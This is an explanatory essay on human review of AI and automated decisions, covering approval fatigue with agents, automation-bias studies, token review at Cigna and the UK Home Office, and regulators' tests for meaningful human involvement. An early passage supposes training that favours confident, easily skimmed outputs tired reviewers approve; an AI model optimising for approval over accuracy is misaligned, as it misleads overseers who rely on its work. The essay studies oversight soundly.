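An office worker might ask an agent to reorganise a shared drive, and the agent keeps asking for permission to open, move or rename files. To judge a request properly, the worker has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and think about what the next step could break, while also finishing the original job. After fifty harmless requests, clicking "approve" becomes a habit. Mitchell and colleagues explain this with the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine approvals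 encourage fast thinking, and people do not easily slow down when the fifty-first request would delete something important.

Like the World Economic Forum article, the paper warns that people who mostly check AI work lose the skills they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine improves, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

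Approvals from tired reviewers could make future AI systems harder to oversee. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI. If they count each approval as a success, training may favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and reports no case of it in a particular product.

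In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue from other people's studies and users' own accounts rather than measuring fatigue themselves. In the research they cite, some experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) adds three user studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors when they saw the usual long list of the agent's steps. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

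One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Only studies that follow the same users for months or years could settle the question.

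Proposed remedies include letting agents take low-risk steps without asking, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers breaks and a change of task. Others are to drop output targets that discourage careful checking and to plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers could also record their own view before seeing the AI's. The heart-sound experiment showed no benefit from this, although it may still help doctors keep up their skills. Sending people fewer requests looks more promising because it removes a cause of the fatigue.

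### What helps reviewers, and what high volume takes away

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions for effective oversight into human, technical and organisational ones. Reviewers need relevant skills and motivation, an interface that helps them see problems, and an employer that gives them time and clear responsibilities. They need less of this to catch an AI's errors than to achieve what the paper calls synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

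As volume rises, reviewers first lose time for each case, and nobody can examine evidence in 1.26 seconds. But more time does not guarantee better review. Participants in the heart-sound study could listen as often as they wanted and still missed many of the AI's errors.

Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. Someone who reads only an AI's summary of a medical consultation cannot tell whether it leaves out an allergy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document next to the AI's text found 50.4% of omissions, and it describes even this figure as optimistic. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw the same facts about applicants that the AI had used, or only slightly more, so they had little basis for correcting it. A real recruiter who has met the applicant may have information that the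 AI lacks.

The most encouraging result comes from a task in which people could check the evidence directly. Courts can issue a default judgment, for instance over an unpaid debt, when the defendant never responds. Nobody then points out mistakes in the creditor's papers, so the court has to find them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites evidence for its findings. With its help, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, worked over 25% faster, and made 62% fewer errors about how much was owed when the lender wrote off the debt. They were reviewing creditors' filings rather than an AI's decisions, so the study does not show that they would catch the assistant's own errors. It does suggest that AI can improve human review if it leads people to the evidence.

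Some evidence also suggests that review works in ordinary practice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined replies to patients that an AI had drafted for clinicians, and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, compared with a rate of 0.69. Clinicians may have filtered out bad drafts, but they may also have used the drafts for simple questions, where the AI makes fewer mistakes. Software counted the errors, which adds some uncertainty.

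High volume makes such independent information harder to use, even when it exists. Reading the original documents usually takes longer than reading the AI's conclusion, so a reviewer with a long queue is likely to skip them.

People can fail to learn when to trust an AI even from immediate feedback, though feedback should help, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for more of it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians found out after every decision whether the patient had recovered, yet they generally kept trusting the labels. In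 a second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, and they failed to notice that too.

Vinas and colleagues had expected this. Doctors who believe the labels give the drug to fewer "less sensitive" patients, so they see fewer recoveries in that group and the label seems right. A doctor would have to compare recovery rates among treated patients in both groups to discover the error, which is hard to do from memory. The experiment gave the doctors no other medical information, so it tested learning from outcomes rather than clinical skill.

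When volume is high, individual reviewers often get no feedback, because they have moved on to thousands of other cases by the time an outcome is known. The organisation, however, can learn more from a high volume of cases if somebody collects and examines the outcomes. A shift that no doctor would notice across 40 patients may be obvious in the records of 40,000. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools are better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

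A higher error rate also makes review more useful, because reviewers have more errors to correct and fewer correct outputs to change by mistake. It may also keep people more alert, since staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has worked flawlessly. But in the heart-sound experiment, most participants did not notice even when half of the recommendations were wrong. Organisations have the most reason to automate on a large scale where the AI is already accurate. Their reviewers then see long runs of correct outputs, though high volume does not itself lower the error rate.

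An organisation can raise the error rate among the cases its reviewers see by sending them only the doubtful ones. In the example with 10,000 decisions, suppose a filter picks out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the 200 errors. Reviewers with the same catch and reversal rates would fix 30 errors and add 9, reducing the total from 200 to 179. If they reviewed all 10,000 decisions, the total would rise to 238.

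## Token review and the tests for it

Token review is a recorded human approval that has no real influence on the outcome. In experiments, the people who judged heart sounds and job applicants had time to look at each case. At work, the employer decides how much time reviewers get and what their software shows them. A series of ordinary workload decisions can turn real review into token review without anyone planning it.

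### How review becomes a formality

At a hypothetical lender, each reviewer checks 100 of an AI system's loan decisions a day, spending about four minutes on each. Applications then rise fourfold, but the lender hires nobody. To prevent a backlog, it sets each reviewer a target of 400 cases a day, which leaves about one minute per case. A reviewer who still reads every application properly gets through 100 and looks like the slowest on the team.

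The software can make agreement the default by preselecting the "accept" button or by treating a case as accepted if nobody has acted by the evening. A reviewer who does nothing then counts as agreeing with the AI. The lender may also introduce batch sign-off, which lets a reviewer approve a list of 50 cases with one click. The reviewer then sees names and scores but has no reason to open the applications.

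The lender may also require a written explanation when a reviewer overrides the AI, but not when the reviewer accepts its decision. If accepting takes five seconds and overriding takes five minutes, one override takes as long as accepting 60 cases. A reviewer with a target to meet will probably override only glaring errors.

As a result, the override rate falls. Managers may take this as proof that the AI is accurate and raise the target again. But an override rate near zero could also mean that nobody is checking the AI's output, and the approval records look the same in both cases.

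### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In March 2023, the newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment acceptable. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. The system is more than a decade old and uses a list that Cigna's staff drew up, so token review doesn't depend on advanced AI.

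According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

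Before PxDx, Cigna paid many cheap claims without looking at them, because a denial that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, the company estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That estimate works out to roughly $135 per denial, so a full review would probably have cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the work on PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Cigna could still have complied with a duty to review by hiring those doctors, or by continuing to pay the claims.

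One denied patient, the physician Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then appealed to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A single case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and appeals would have exposed few of the others, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica also reported on a letter to Cigna in which the US representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers raised the possibility that PxDx was making policyholders pay for care their insurance should cover.

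Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care because the review happens after the treatment. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna argues that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial. It says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical literature. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but does not give another one in the filing.

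This defence is partly reasonable, because a doctor who only has to confirm that a code appears on a list has little to judge, and a quick check may be enough. But Cigna told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, which is a medical judgement about a person. If the figure of 1.2 seconds is roughly right, the doctors hardly had time to read the codes.

Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the court dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their health plans. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the policyholders could not point to anything in the plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The court allowed two other claims to continue. One is that Cigna breached its duty under federal law to act in its members' interests. The other, under California's unfair competition law, relies on a state rule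 that licensed physicians must decide whether care is medically necessary.

One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Only one of the other two still has a claim under the unfair competition law. Later that month, the parties proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other policyholders, and written arguments on that question would run until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the parties filed the proposal, the court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate, and a similar case against Cigna was under way in Connecticut.

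California's legislature responded to automated denials with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history, where applicable, and individual circumstances. The software must also take account of the individual patient rather than rely only on data about groups.

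SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider as well as who the reviewer must be. A doctor who saw only a procedure code, a diagnosis code and a coverage policy would have trouble showing that they had considered the patient's circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could still show the doctor the medical history and allow only a few seconds to read it. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

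### The Home Office's recommendations

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend particular migrants for decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International received documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions, and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

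Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes two features that encourage officials to accept the tool's recommendations. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

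The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, ruled on a dispute over what the Home Office had to disclose. According to the ICO's decision, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff may reject them, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the documents to protect immigration controls.

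The Home Office's answer covers the officials' authority but not whether they have enough time. A ministry with no target for acceptances can still expect officials to clear a certain number of cases a day, which would favour whichever answer is quicker. Privacy International's account shows that the design makes acceptance easier. It does not include rejection rates or the time officials spend on each case, and it does not show how often they accept recommendations they should have rejected.

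Organisations also have a good reason to ask people why they reject a recommendation, since they can learn from the answers where their system goes wrong. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, tells organisations to keep a log of overrides "including the reasons why". The Home Office could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a short reason in a random selection of accepted cases. Officials would not know in advance which acceptances they would have to justify.

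Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool that the Home Office uses when reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International argues in its summary, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, that human review is inadequate and that the Home Office may "in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22(1). The complaint also covers transparency, the legal basis for the tools and how long the Home Office keeps the data. The summary does not report a ruling.

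### What regulators count as meaningful

The EU's data protection authorities set the basic test in guidelines last revised in February 2018, which Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in its assessment of the risks to people's data.

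The guidelines also give an example of what is enough, in which a person reviews a system's recommendation about someone and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. The other factors matter because a reviewer who sees only the AI's score has nothing to compare it with.

Failing this test can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for the ride-hailing company Uber to such decisions. Drivers for its competitor Ola have also gone to court over them.

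The AEPD turns the EU test into a more detailed checklist. A reviewer needs the formal power to change the outcome, which a prison officer lacks if their job is only to carry out a judge's parole decision. The reviewer also needs suitable training, so a health professional who reviews an automated diagnosis should come from the relevant specialty. The AEPD then asks whether anyone pressures the reviewer to agree with the system. An organisation that has spent a lot on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many decisions they can dispute, or make disputes harmful to their careers.

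Reviewers also need a chance to intervene before the decision takes effect, information about the case and the system, suitable software, and enough time for each decision. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. Over an eight-hour day, that person would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible. Other duties may leave the reviewer even less time.

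The Dutch data protection authority published its own guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. The consultation draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), starts from the same EU guidelines. The Dutch government's summary, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), describes the final guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. A lender might ask whether its staff understand the scores, whether the screen steers them towards agreement, when in the process they step in, and who would notice if they stopped reading. The guidance treats token review as a fault in how an organisation works, which fits the Cigna and Home Office cases better than blaming careless individuals.

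Most of these criteria concern the conditions for review, such as authority, training and time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also considers the result, defining meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). The participants in the heart-sound experiment, who at first made a good system's results worse, could have met much of the AEPD's checklist without meeting the EDPS's definition.

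A test based on results is harder to enforce than one based on the conditions of review, because somebody has to find out which decisions were right. An inspector can check in an afternoon how much time reviewers have for each case, but may need months of outcomes to learn whether the reviewers improve decisions. When the right answer never becomes known, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan, inspectors have to rely mainly on the conditions.

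### The ICO's position on spot checks

UK law now includes the idea of meaningful involvement in its text. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO explained how it reads this phrase in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

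According to the draft, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The ICO expects people to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone, and expects organisations to record how the human was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, because a designer can't change the outcome for a particular person. Entering the data doesn't count either if the system then decides alone.

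The draft also rejects ad hoc spot checks as a way to meet the test, because the ICO assesses human involvement separately for each decision. If a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions and checks 100 of them, the other 9,900 have had no human involvement. The checks can still be valuable, since they may reveal a fault that the lender can then fix for everyone.

This seems to be the right reading of the law. A rejected applicant would gain little from knowing that somebody had carefully reviewed a stranger's case. Under this reading, a lender can't reduce its duty to involve people by reviewing only a sample of cases, however good the sample is.

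The ICO found similar gaps in recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to an article on the legal directory Chambers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was told in training to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

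One recruitment process can produce both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, because a manager may review the successful candidate's application closely but barely look at the rejected candidate's. The ICO concludes that human involvement has to cover every candidate. Employers that don't want this can make solely automated decisions instead, but must then apply the legal safeguards for them.

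The March text still appears to be a draft. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed "our forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps and described a code of practice on the subject as future work. The draft is a good indication of how the regulator thinks. Its details may change, but the wording of Article 22A is already law.

### Parliament's committee on human rights

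The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. In a passage on oversight quoted by the computer scientist Tom Crick in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wrote, "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick's summary, the committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

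Employers may find this harder to provide than authority or training, because even reviewers who form their own judgment first may then defer to the AI, as some did in the heart-sound experiment. An employer could hide the AI's output until the reviewer has decided, but then it would pay for a full human decision in every case, which it bought the system to avoid.

Crick adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgement, and the practical power to do so in the time available. He also cites a 2022 study by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that such policies often expect people to do things that they can't reliably do, and may make flawed systems look safer than they are. This is an objection to relying on human review at all, even when a reviewer meets the regulators' criteria. (Crick is a scientific adviser to the government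 but was writing in a personal capacity.)

Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee's report makes 20 formal recommendations to the government. They include a dedicated AI law and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline has passed without any commitments, so the recommendations remain advisory.

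### Ten reviewers and 200,000 cases

An extreme case makes the regulators' criteria easier to judge. If ten reviewers have to approve 200,000 decisions a day, each has about 1.26 seconds per decision, which is close to the average that ProPublica reported at Cigna. Even if every application were only one page long, each reviewer would have to read nearly 48 pages a minute, more than twice the speed in the AEPD's example of an unfeasible workload.

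| What a reviewer needs | Do the ten reviewers have it? |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes, if their employer really lets them override the system |
| Training and competence | Possibly, if the employer chooses and trains them well |
| Freedom from pressure to agree | Doubtful, since anyone who reads a file falls behind |
| Relevant information | In theory, but they have no time to open it |
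| Enough time for each decision | No |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect | Yes, if the system waits for their approval |
| Real involvement in every decision | No |

The employer could truthfully show an inspector the reviewers' training certificates, 200,000 logged approvals and a job description that gives the reviewers full authority. None of this would make the review meaningful, because the reviewers can't use their authority or training in 1.26 seconds. Under the EU guidelines, all 200,000 decisions would very probably count as solely automated.

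The reviewers could instead spend four minutes on each of 1,050 cases and leave the other 198,950 to the system. On the ICO's reasoning, the decisions left to the system would still be solely automated. But this is the better arrangement, because 1,050 people get a proper review and the employer knows which decisions need a legal exception and safeguards. If the reviewers click through everything, nobody gets a proper review and the problem doesn't show in the records.

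Sending the reviewers only refusals might not be enough either. If the system refuses 5% of applicants, the reviewers have 10,000 refusals a day and about 25 seconds for each. In that time they could perhaps spot a missing document or an obviously wrong income, but could hardly weigh all the relevant data. Giving each refusal four minutes would take about 95 reviewers, far fewer than the 1,900 needed for all the cases, and a large lender might be able to afford them.

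Neither the AEPD nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum review time or override rate. A minimum time would be easy to enforce but easy to evade, since reviewers could leave a file open for the required time without reading it. A minimum override rate would be worse, because reviewers of an accurate system would have to reverse correct decisions to reach it. Without these minimums, a regulator and an employer can reasonably disagree about borderline cases, but 1.26 seconds per case is clearly too short.

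### Who takes the blame

Token review can also harm the reviewers. Suppose the system in this example gets 2% of its decisions wrong. Each of the ten reviewers approves 20,000 decisions a day, including about 400 errors. In the same seven hours, a reviewer could examine 105 cases properly, and would find about two errors in them even with perfect judgement. The reviewer is still on record as having approved the other 398, and could be blamed if one of them ruins somebody.

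The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly calls a human overseer who takes on responsibility for a system's errors a "liability sponge".

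Cigna's letter refusing to pay for van Terheyden's blood test carried a medical director's signature. She had not designed PxDx or decided how many doctors would share the work, but the letter presented the refusal as her medical decision. ProPublica then named her and two other doctors and reported how many claims each had denied. The California lawsuit, however, is against the Cigna companies and not the doctors, so blame does not always stay with the person who signed.

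Data protection law also places the main responsibility on the organisation. Under the GDPR, the controller has to comply with Article 22, and a reviewer's signature does not transfer that duty. An employer may still discipline the reviewer, and a professional body may investigate a doctor who signed without looking. Lazcoz and de Hert see accountability as the main reason for requiring a human reviewer, but token review can weaken accountability if the controller uses the reviewer as an excuse.

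The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to organisations that deploy their systems and are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. A deployer can then blame its own reviewer, who usually has the least influence of anyone involved. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should recognise how much human involvement varies between systems, and should avoid making scapegoats of people who had little control.

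A reviewer who has an hour for a case, the full file and the power to change the result, but approves it unread, deserves at least some of the blame for any error that results. Fair investigators would ask whether a careful person with the same workload, information and authority could have prevented the error. They need records of how many cases the reviewer had that day and what was on the screen, as well as the approval itself. The employer normally holds those records, so a reviewer with an impossible workload has good reason to object in writing and keep a copy.

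## Relabelling automated decisions as decision support

A lender with ten reviewers and 200,000 decisions a day can't review each one meaningfully. Instead of hiring more people or accepting the rules for solely automated decisions, it may say that its software no longer rejects applicants but gives staff a score, a recommendation or a priority, and that the staff decide. If this is true, the lender no longer makes solely automated decisions, but if the staff simply follow the score, the process is the same as before.

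Labelling automated decisions as decision support makes them hard to count. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among those with at least 250 employees, the figure was 10%. The ICO says many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support", and infers that the figures are low because many systems keep some human involvement.

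This may be too generous, because businesses classify themselves in such a survey and can answer that they don't automate decisions whether their human review is careful or token. The ICO also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of AI applications in UK finance involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, so the share that counts as automated depends heavily on the definition.

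The UK government's register of algorithmic tools partly avoids this problem because central government departments must list tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even if an official makes the final decision. By November 2025, the register contained more than 100 systems, including tools that score benefit claims for risk and prioritise tax investigations.

### When a score is the decision

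The leading European case on scoring is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

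The Court considered whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and scoring people in this way is profiling. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that, on the question of effect, the Court relied on the finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score was itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) because the bank "draws strongly" on it.

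The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank but not from SCHUFA. The bank would usually be unable to explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

However, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score, which the Court took from the German court that referred the case. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. Suppose a credit agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, while the other examines their finances and refuses 55%. The score is probably a decision at the first bank but perhaps not at the second, and the agency may not know how either bank uses it.

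The Court's ruling still allows solely automated credit scoring if it falls under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and has the required safeguards. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the Court sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

The same reasoning seems to apply when a lender calculates the score itself. The lender could say in its policy that the score is only one of several factors, but that would not help if its staff still refused nearly everyone with a low score.

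### Choosing whom to investigate

Tax offices and benefit agencies also use software for triage, choosing which cases staff should examine. This software doesn't set anyone's tax or stop anyone's benefits, so an agency can plausibly say that the software only organises the work. In April 2024, the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether such tools needed new legislation. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), dated 10 October.

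The Dutch tax office runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. For example, a rule might select first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. If no rule applies, the software issues an assessment without anyone looking at the return. If a rule applies, the return leaves the automatic process and may go to an official.

The authority concluded that this selection is a decision, because Article 22 covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The selection is often also profiling, since the software applies a general assumption to people without knowing whether it is true of them. This includes the people it doesn't select. If a tool marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also given the other 99% a low-risk profile.

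But Article 22 applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and the authority thinks that selecting someone for an ordinary check usually has neither. Those selected may have to provide more information, wait longer for their assessment or face a higher chance that someone discovers a mistake. An agency may therefore let software choose whom to check, as long as an official is meaningfully involved before any further consequences follow.

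The answer changes if the selection itself does more harm. The authority's examples include an unannounced home visit based only on the software's choice, sharing the risk label with other public bodies, and selecting people year after year because of an earlier selection. In those cases the agency needs either a human decision before the consequences follow or a specific law with safeguards.

A selection tool can also affect whole groups. Suppose 10% of tax returns in each of two groups contain an error, but the software selects 5% of the first group's returns and 50% of the second's for checking, whether or not they contain errors. If officials find every error in the returns they check, they will correct 0.5% of the first group's returns and 5% of the second's. People in the second group are ten times as likely to face a correction, although they make no more mistakes. Each correction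 may be right, but the Dutch authority considers a structurally higher chance of corrections and investigations significant once it is serious enough. It does not say how much higher the chance must be.

When nobody checks a return, the assessment is fully automated and has a legal effect. Dutch law generally allows public bodies to automate decisions, but not decisions based on profiling. The authority reasons that these assessments are not based on profiling, because the software relies on facts supplied by the taxpayer, a bank or an employer. Profiling affects only whether an official looks at the return. This distinction is reasonable when the assessment follows the declared figures, but would be much weaker if the software used a risk profile to change them.

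Agencies that select cases without a specific law must also test their rules for discrimination, beforehand and periodically, and tell people that they were selected, though this can usually wait until the final decision. The officials who handle the selected cases need to know how the rules work, or their decisions may still count as solely automated. The authority also rules out selection criteria that nobody can properly check, such as the weights in a neural network, if they would prevent people from defending themselves in court. It had not investigated the tax office, so its advice does not establish whether the office met these conditions.

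### The AI Act's exemptions

A triage tool that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR can still be high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by what the provider intends them to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler. The Commission considers this software high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

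Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of their use. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify:

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
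| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Performs a preparatory task | Finding legal provisions relevant to a benefit decision | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

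An exemption removes the high-risk duties of both the provider and the deployer, including human oversight. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

*Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, notes that the Commission appears to leave no general exemption for systems that pose little risk. To be exempt, a system has to meet one of the four conditions, which the Commission says it will interpret narrowly. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, so most tools that score individual borrowers cannot be exempt, even if a bank does not rely heavily on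 the score.

Condition (c) allows a system to compare a completed human assessment with earlier decisions, but the system may not be meant to replace or influence that assessment without "proper human review". According to the Commission, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and take into account both the system's finding and the elements considered in the first assessment.

For example, a system might find that a teacher has given one class lower marks than usual. A colleague could then reread the essays to check whether the marks were fair. If the school instead raised the marks just because the system had flagged them, there would be no proper review and the condition would fail. It would also fail if the system flagged too many essays for anyone to reread. A provider that relies on this condition to avoid the oversight duties may therefore still need its customers to have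 enough human reviewers.

### Why adding a person does not change the risk class

A provider can't make a system low-risk simply by telling customers to keep a person involved, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission accepts that human involvement may help show that a system has only a procedural or preparatory role, but the system's own task must still be limited.

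The draft's recruitment examples apply this principle to tools that companies often describe as decision support. One tool ranks candidates, and recruiters may review or override its recommendations. The Commission considers it high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another tool, also high-risk, combines background checks into a risk score. People formally review candidates, but employers may exclude those with a high score before anyone opens their files.

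Providers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with a job description, and a third ranks the results. If their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission would classify them as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

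A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to rule out a use. If a provider excludes recruitment there but promotes its product for recruitment elsewhere, the European Commission would still treat recruitment as an intended use. The limits on use have to be clear and consistent across the contract, instructions, advertising and technical documents.

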